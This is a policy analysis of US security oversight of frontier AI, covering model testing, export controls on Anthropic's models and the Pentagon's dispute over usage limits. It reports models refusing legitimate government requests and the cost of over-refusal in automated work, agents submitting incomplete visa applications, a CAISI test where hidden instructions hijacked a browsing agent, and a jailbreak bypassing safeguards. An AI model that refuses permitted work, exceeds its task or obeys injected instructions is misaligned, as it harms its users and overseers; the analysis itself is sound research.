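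American pipeline regulation offers evidence for both sides. The Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines until 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut its main fuel line. Within weeks, the agency began issuing mandatory rules. Operators complained that some of the rules required measures unsuited to their equipment, and in 2022 the agency switched to rules that set goals and left companies more choice of methods. The voluntary guidelines had not been enough, but the agency took more than a year to write workable rules.

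A modest security requirement for AI developers seems justified now. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly close to SL3, so they should be able to meet a rule set at about that level, with independent inspections, and it would put pressure on companies with weaker security. A deadline for SL4 would be harder to defend until someone knows how much it would slow research. The inspectors should not work for the AI Security Center, because developers need to be able to admit a weakness to the center without fear of a penalty.

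### Government-run secure facilities

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September 2026 to plan how national security agencies would get enough computing power. The White House wanted the plan to include high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI. NSM-25 had also directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to build facilities suited to frontier AI where appropriate. Both memoranda covered the government's own use of AI, not safer facilities for companies to train their models.

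Others would involve the state in the training itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that private companies could not protect the most powerful models from China and that the government would eventually take charge. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The commission envisaged long-term contracts and funding for AI companies, not necessarily a government laboratory.

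A government site could have armed guards, shielded rooms and staff with clearances, but intelligence agencies have lost valuable files of their own. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. In 2017 WikiLeaks published CIA hacking tools that a CIA programmer had leaked. Those files were much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so the leaks are a better guide to the risk of losing training methods than of losing weights.

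Clearance rules would also keep out many of the people who build frontier models. The House Intelligence Committee's bill would deny intelligence funding to the national laboratories unless they refused entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. If Congress applied the same condition to a secure training site, a developer might have to exclude some of its best engineers to use it.

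A mixed arrangement is more plausible. A company would run its own machines on guarded federal land, and the government would vet everyone with access to the weights. The Energy Department took a step in this direction in 2025, when it selected four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. It did so mainly to speed up construction and power supply, rather than to protect secrets. A developer would still have to copy a model to ordinary, internet-connected data centres to sell it widely, so a secure site would fully protect the weights only until release.

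## When can security agencies test or restrict a new model?

American agencies can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. No federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing or to wait for approval before releasing it. But the Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners use a model, and in June 2026 it used that power so abruptly that Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide.

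### Testing by agreement

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The first agreements came before NSM-25, which divided the testing between agencies by subject, and CAISI kept testing models after President Trump rescinded the memorandum.

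| Body | What it looks for | What it can do about a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons | Report it to the developer |
| Energy Department | Help with nuclear and radiological weapons | Report it and help design safeguards |
| NSA | Advanced hacking ability, on secret tests | Designate the model a "covered frontier model" |
| Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Risk that foreign military or intelligence users will get the model | Require a licence for foreign users |

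The public usually learns test results only if the developer publishes them. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Testers who combined the flaws with hidden instructions to the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A month earlier, Anthropic had described a filter, built with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, that separated harmful questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Both developers wanted to fix the problem, but the testers could not have stopped them from selling their products if they had refused.

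### A secret test and a voluntary wait

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified assessment of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has only a consultative role in the design.

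A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

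This assessment measures how good a model is at hacking, and the order sets no penalty for a high score. The order also rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence for new models. A developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold and release it the next day, though that might provoke officials who have other powers.

Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical. Fudan University found that early drafts had a longer and stricter review.

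The law firm briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) stressed that the order, though voluntary, sets up a lasting system. Another, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Skadden, 2026), advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Both points seem right. Once the NSA has a working test and companies have planned around it, Congress would need to change fairly little to make the test compulsory.

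### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restriction

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter placing its two newest models under export controls. Fable 5 was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 was more capable and more tightly restricted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the controls took effect immediately and barred foreign users, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

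*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the document as an "is-informed" letter. American export regulations normally list the goods and technology that need a licence. With an is-informed letter, the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Under those regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so a letter can cover a company's own foreign engineers.

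Applying export controls to a running model was new. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the weights, and that officials had not generally treated such remote use of American software as an export. The department might argue that an answer containing a working cyberattack is itself controlled technology. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the department lifted the restriction.

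The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's limits on finding software flaws. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Amazon researchers had identified the risk, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Reuters reported a broader worry in the department that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could acquire the models.

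Restricting foreigners is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use it just as well. The letter still allowed American citizens to use Fable 5, and the jailbreak became harmless only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. In the department's defence, export control may have been the only power it could use within a day, and the department most wanted to exclude foreign military services.

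Early access does not seem to have prevented the problem. American intelligence agencies had seen the models before the restriction, and Anthropic staff were working with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. If the agencies looked for jailbreaks, they either missed this one or did not persuade anyone to delay the release.

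On 26 June a further letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic would work with the government on standards for security assessments. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had by then added safeguards against the jailbreak and agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, and within days some users complained that it performed worse.

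Baran (2026) reports that the department had revised its estimate of the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. The department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The restriction showed developers that the order's ban on mandatory licensing gives them little protection, because the ban covers only the order's own testing framework and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. They cite reports that other leading developers have since agreed to government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's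 advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company can still decline such requests, but it now knows that the department may respond by restricting its model.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under the DNI, Jay Clayton, is trying to make these dealings more routine. It held its first meeting on 15 October. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, it set up three committees:

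- Reporting and response, under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Critical infrastructure, under Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office
- Law enforcement and responsibility, under Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission

Sacks is to lead a study of risks. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the group has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if the count starts on 4 October. According to the White House, members formally established the group for 120 days at its first meeting, which would put the end at 12 February. Nobody has said publicly who would run a permanent reporting system afterwards.

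Michael's committee is to develop ways for developers to give the government early warnings and regular notice of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Break-ins are fairly distinct events, but people find minor jailbreaks of popular chatbots all the time, and reporting every one would make the serious cases hard to spot. A workable rule might cover only jailbreaks that get a model to help with a major attack, and it would need a reporting deadline. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure gives companies 72 hours to report serious cyber incidents, but CISA has spent years on the regulation needed to apply it.

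Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He cited tests between May and August in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force can recommend a reporting requirement for all developers, but Congress would probably have to create it.

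The group is also to implement the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that companies made in late September. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead the working group on it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, but it could still have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its practices. Clayton told CNBC that the commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

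### When a model finds a flaw that spies want

A model that searches software for flaws will sometimes find one that an intelligence service would rather use than see repaired. If the NSA finds it, the agency is supposed to put it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the process's 2017 charter, the main steps are:

1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, run by the NSA, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
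2. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board of intelligence, security and civilian departments decides, by majority vote if necessary. A White House official directs the process.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the product's maker, normally within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

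The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying and how likely others are to find it. Agreements with foreign or private partners can limit disclosure, so a flaw the government bought from a contractor may stay secret without a full review.

An AI developer is outside this process. When its model finds a flaw, the developer can report it directly to the product's maker or to the clearinghouse that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must form with industry under the June order. The clearinghouse checks reported flaws, coordinates searches for new ones and sets priorities for repairs. The order requires appropriate limits on how agencies use the unreleased models they receive. It does not require limits on how they use reported flaws, and it does not forbid the NSA from exploiting one while the maker is still working on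 a patch.

Section 710 of the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would order a review of security flaws in AI systems, such as one that lets an attacker take over an agent. It would not close this gap, because the review would not cover the flaws that AI finds in browsers, phones and other ordinary software, which are probably a larger problem.

Foreign Policy's *Is the NSA Doing More Harm Than Good in Not Disclosing Exploits?* (2017) argued that disclosing a flaw improves security only if an adversary already has it or finds it independently. AI makes independent discovery more likely. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within three years is about 16%. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, an assumed figure, the chance would be about 88%. In October 2026 two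 members of an OpenAI-led group of cyber defenders independently found the same serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*

A counterargument is that fixing one flaw may achieve very little. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020) quotes the security expert Dan Geer's point that removing one flaw out of six helps noticeably, but removing one out of six thousand does not. Nobody knows how many flaws typical software contains. Disclosure also starts a race between attackers and defenders. The PHP developers announced their flaw 18 hours before the patch was due, and an accidentally released video let others work out how to exploit it before then.

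### The encryption warning

On 2 December 2026 the NSA disclosed that leading AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. A US official said the warning did not concern the theoretical findings Anthropic had published earlier that week, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

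The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The advice is consistent with that statement because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A message recorded today that must stay secret for ten years could be read in five if a practical attack exists by then.

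Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, because neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or published the method. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Better evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which intend to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They would be unlikely to do this for a trivial finding.

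### One agency to exploit flaws and repair them

The NSA warned the public about these weaknesses but may also gain from them. A warning makes future messages harder to read, but it does not protect foreign traffic the agency has already recorded. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the NSA knew before it warned the public. It is also not publicly known whether officials put the weaknesses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

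The NSA has a mixed record of disclosing software flaws. The *Washington Post* reported that it had used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years and told Microsoft only after the agency's hacking tools were stolen. A patch had been available for two months when the WannaCry attack began, but many owners had not installed it. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about another serious Windows flaw, which the *Post* called "a major shift" towards defence. The December 2026 warning is a weaker test of the agency's priorities, because at least two companies already knew about the weaknesses and American networks depended on the same encryption. Outsiders never see the hardest cases, which are flaws that only the NSA knows about.

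The published figures are of limited use. The DNI's office reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had previously kept secret, but did not report how many the government was still keeping secret.

There are good reasons to have attackers and defenders in the same agency. People who break into foreign networks know which weaknesses matter, and they may notice that a rival is using one. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm out of the agency. Three years later the NSA integrated its offensive and defensive staff more closely instead.

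The arrangement also reduces trust in the NSA. In 2013 leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it had planted a weakness in an official standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. Companies that remember this may hesitate to send the agency the flaws they find. The government could reduce the conflict by having CISA receive the reports, setting a short deadline for telling the product's maker, and barring any agency from exploiting a reported flaw in the meantime. Congress could also require a yearly count of flaws kept secret, which would give an adversary almost no help in finding them.

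The NSA has a similar conflict of interest when it tests models, because it also uses them. Fudan University cites reporting that the agency kept using Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview after the June restriction. NSA hackers could benefit from using a new model thirty days before anyone else, unless the agency's agreement with the developer prevents it.

### Should an intelligence chief oversee AI?

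The DNI sees information that a civilian regulator does not. If a developer reports a jailbreak, the DNI's staff can check whether a foreign intelligence service is already using it, and he can bring together the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to respond. Clayton also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose financial risks, from 2017 to 2020. That experience is unusual for a DNI, and his successor may not have it.

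The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) is poorly suited to regulation. It has no general legal power over private companies, and its other work conflicts with a regulator's, since a jailbreak that worries a regulator may be useful to a spy who wants a model to ignore its safeguards. Foreign customers may also trust an American developer less if its incident reports go to the DNI. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Even the House Intelligence Committee, which helps supervise the DNI, writes and debates most of its annual bill behind closed doors, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The DNI also has no special knowledge of consumer harm or jobs, and the task force has already assigned workforce effects to the Labor Department.

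Clayton's plan avoids the worst of these problems by leaving enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. But he has described the government as "the cop on the beat", and a temporary committee under an intelligence chief is an odd group to design the rules. It would be safer to send incident reports to a civilian office with published rules, and that office could pass on the reports that intelligence agencies need. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it would need a far larger budget, and it would have to stop reporting informally to the White House for companies to regard it as independent.

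## Can an AI company limit how spies and soldiers use its models?

An agency that tests a model may also want to buy it, and the company may want to restrict how the agency uses it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on two such restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain under two different laws. One federal court has struck down the first declaration, and another has upheld the second.

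### What agencies use models for

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Agencies also build their own tools. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarises unclassified material.

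Staff can't paste secrets into a public chatbot, so for classified work a developer gives a copy of its model to the government or to a contractor, which installs it on an approved network after the Pentagon and the cloud provider have tested it. Developers also adapt models for these customers. Claude Gov, which national security agencies have used since March 2025, has fewer restrictions than the commercial version of Claude. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, used the commercial version in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts.

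In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI. Together, the four agreements would total at most about 0.1% of the Pentagon's yearly budget. Agencies have also wanted the newest models. In April 2026 news reports said that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, less than two months after President Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology.

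There is little public evidence of how much these models help. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and an Anthropic executive testified that government customers had praised its performance, but neither statement is a measurement. A better-known figure is for Maven, an older system that helps the military find targets. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army unit using Maven could use about 20 people to do work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven relied mainly on image recognition, so the figure is little evidence of how much chatbots help.

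Adoption has been slow partly because of security checks. Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret projects took 18 months, long enough for a developer to replace its best model more than once. The Pentagon has since moved faster with unclassified work. It launched a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 and said within months that more than a million people had used it, though that number doesn't measure whether their work improved.

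### Three ways to set a limit

A supplier can write a limit into its contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep technical control over who can use the model and when it changes.

A contract can draw fine distinctions, for example between surveillance of foreigners and of Americans. But the supplier has to find out about a violation before it can complain. Anthropic cannot see what Pentagon staff ask Claude on classified systems, so it would depend on the customer's honesty or on a leak to learn of one. The court called Anthropic's usage policy on those systems a "purely contractual limit".

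Trained behaviour is part of the model's weights, so it works even on an isolated network. It is cruder than a contract, though, because a model usually can't tell from the text of a request whether a list of targets is for an exercise or an attack, and it may refuse legitimate work. According to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media opinion article that sides with the Pentagon, the record in one of the court cases describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence.

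Even rare refusals can disrupt automated work. If a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of requests, someone who asks one question will rarely be refused, but a job that makes 200 requests has a 63% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), assuming refusals are independent.

Developers have the most technical control over models they run themselves. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 because customers were using it through the company's own service. It can't do that to copies on classified networks, and it gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut them down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores.

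The supplier can still withhold the next version, which leaves the customer with an ageing model, or train that version differently. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model and can test it first, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations.

### The two disputed uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Both bans had been in its Pentagon terms from the start.

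Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language for three months. Meanwhile, in January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude is a danger, while using the act would imply that it is indispensable.

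Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised such a boycott.

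Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions, that it had become hostile in the press, and that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during an operation.

The claim about an approval role has some basis. Michael said in a later declaration that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its two prohibitions if the Pentagon asked for permission in real time. A commander under attack could hardly rely on that. But the offer covered only the two prohibited uses, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over other operations. The evidence about the questioned operation is weaker. An unnamed executive had raised the operation with a software supplier, but Michael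 identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
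| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech | Accepted | Rejected |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that § 3252 was aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The strongest evidence that the security concern was a pretext was an email Michael sent Amodei about the draft contract. He wrote "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

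Lin also noted that the Pentagon's explanation had changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of a harmful update. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

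The appeals court was more deferential from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused in April to suspend the second designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

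Much depended on the word "manipulate" in § 4713. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Every developer arranges how its model behaves, so on this reading the law could reach almost any AI supplier whose model refuses requests. The Pentagon would still have to show a national security risk, but judges give it wide latitude on that. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

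The rulings can coexist because they interpret different statutes, but they describe the government's motive in ways that are hard to reconcile. This is partly because Lin also considered the presidential order and the boycott, where the evidence that the government meant to punish was stronger. Her reading of the sabotage law seems right, since the restriction was announced, not hidden. The § 4713 question is closer because that statute's wording is broader.

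For now, the second designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 20 November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether it was still using Claude for other purposes. He also complained that the company banned battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans go well beyond the two restrictions described in the court record, and he may have been referring to Anthropic's standard terms.

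On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

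### The rule against switching off

NSPM-11 addresses the same dispute without naming Anthropic. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend, and that no one materially modifies such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses "or other means". In a fact sheet, the White House blamed Biden's policy for a dependence on single suppliers that had left the armed forces "exposed".

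Section 2(c) is demanding because it uses the word "capability". If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can still switch it off even when a clause forbids it. An agency that took the wording literally would want a copy on machines the developer can't reach. But a cloud company often runs those machines, and it is a commercial entity too. The practical answer is probably to combine government-controlled access, a second supplier and penalties for interruption.

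It is less clear how NSPM-11 treats contractual limits on use. These limits don't physically prevent anyone from using a model, and the memorandum does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". But section 2(c) also calls for systems that are "steerable", which the White House defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. That suggests agencies should be able to change what a model has been trained to refuse. Section 2(d) forbids unlawful surveillance, but this does not address Anthropic's objection that some lawful surveillance goes too far.

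Keeping the developer out can delay repairs, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw must get approval before correcting the government's copy. Every additional copy of the weights also gives a foreign service another place to steal them from.

Section 3(b) enforces the policy by requiring the Secretary of War, the DNI and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract and may make it liable for the cost of a replacement. It can also terminate for convenience, but then it normally pays for work already done. One refusal would probably not amount to a repeated pattern, but NSPM-11 does not specify how many would.

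Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year if they consider the relationship necessary for national security, for instance to meet an urgent operational need or to test a model. They must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 has no rule on renewals. The waivers reduce the risk that a dispute will deprive an agency of the best model, but they also weaken the threat, because the supplier that agencies most need is the most likely to get a waiver.

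Critics wanted more protection for the public. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the memorandum paid "lip service" to civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

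### What other suppliers accept

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and said it had kept prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. In early March it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

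OpenAI differed mainly in how it proposed to enforce its limits. It tied several of them to existing law and Pentagon policy, and it planned to run the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei called such measures "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked, though he was criticising a competitor. The filters could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. They are also hard to reconcile with section 2(c), because a company that can block requests can prevent use, unless the government controls the filter.

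xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February. Google had dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year earlier, and press reports in April 2026 said that it had agreed to any lawful government purpose. The reported agreement stated that the model was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Meta has allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use its open-weight Llama models since November 2024. It cannot withdraw a model that an agency has already downloaded, so its only means of control is the licence.

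The government also chooses its suppliers, and it has rejected DeepSeek. Section 6604 of the 2026 intelligence act bars the company's products from national security systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research. An agency could run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own computers without sending data to China, but the models would still have whatever behaviour the developer had trained into them, including political bias or hidden flaws. Congress had the danger of covert foreign interference in mind when it passed § 3252, and DeepSeek's models are much closer to that danger than the Anthropic dispute is.

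### Who should decide?

The government argues that elected officials, acting under laws passed by Congress, should decide how the country fights and spies, because a chief executive answers to shareholders and can't see the intelligence behind a decision. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank aligned with Trump, but the point does not depend on its politics, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work.

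The best reply is that declining to sell something is different from vetoing a military decision. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. This reply is weaker if only one company has the model an agency needs, or if all the leading developers insist on the same limit. Neither was true here, and the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, so the designation looks excessive.

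Anthropic's first argument is that the law has fallen behind what AI can do. An agency may lawfully hold far more information about Americans than its staff can read. If reviewing one person's records takes ten minutes, reviewing 100 million people's would take about 8,300 analysts a year. A model could do it without new staff, so the size of the workforce would no longer limit how many records an agency can review, even though the law has not changed.

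Supporters of the government's position can answer that Congress, not a supplier, should fix the law. One company's contract doesn't protect anybody if the agency can use another company's model. The term "mass surveillance" is also vague. Anthropic and an agency could honestly disagree about whether it covers screening a million airline passengers' records for links to terrorism.

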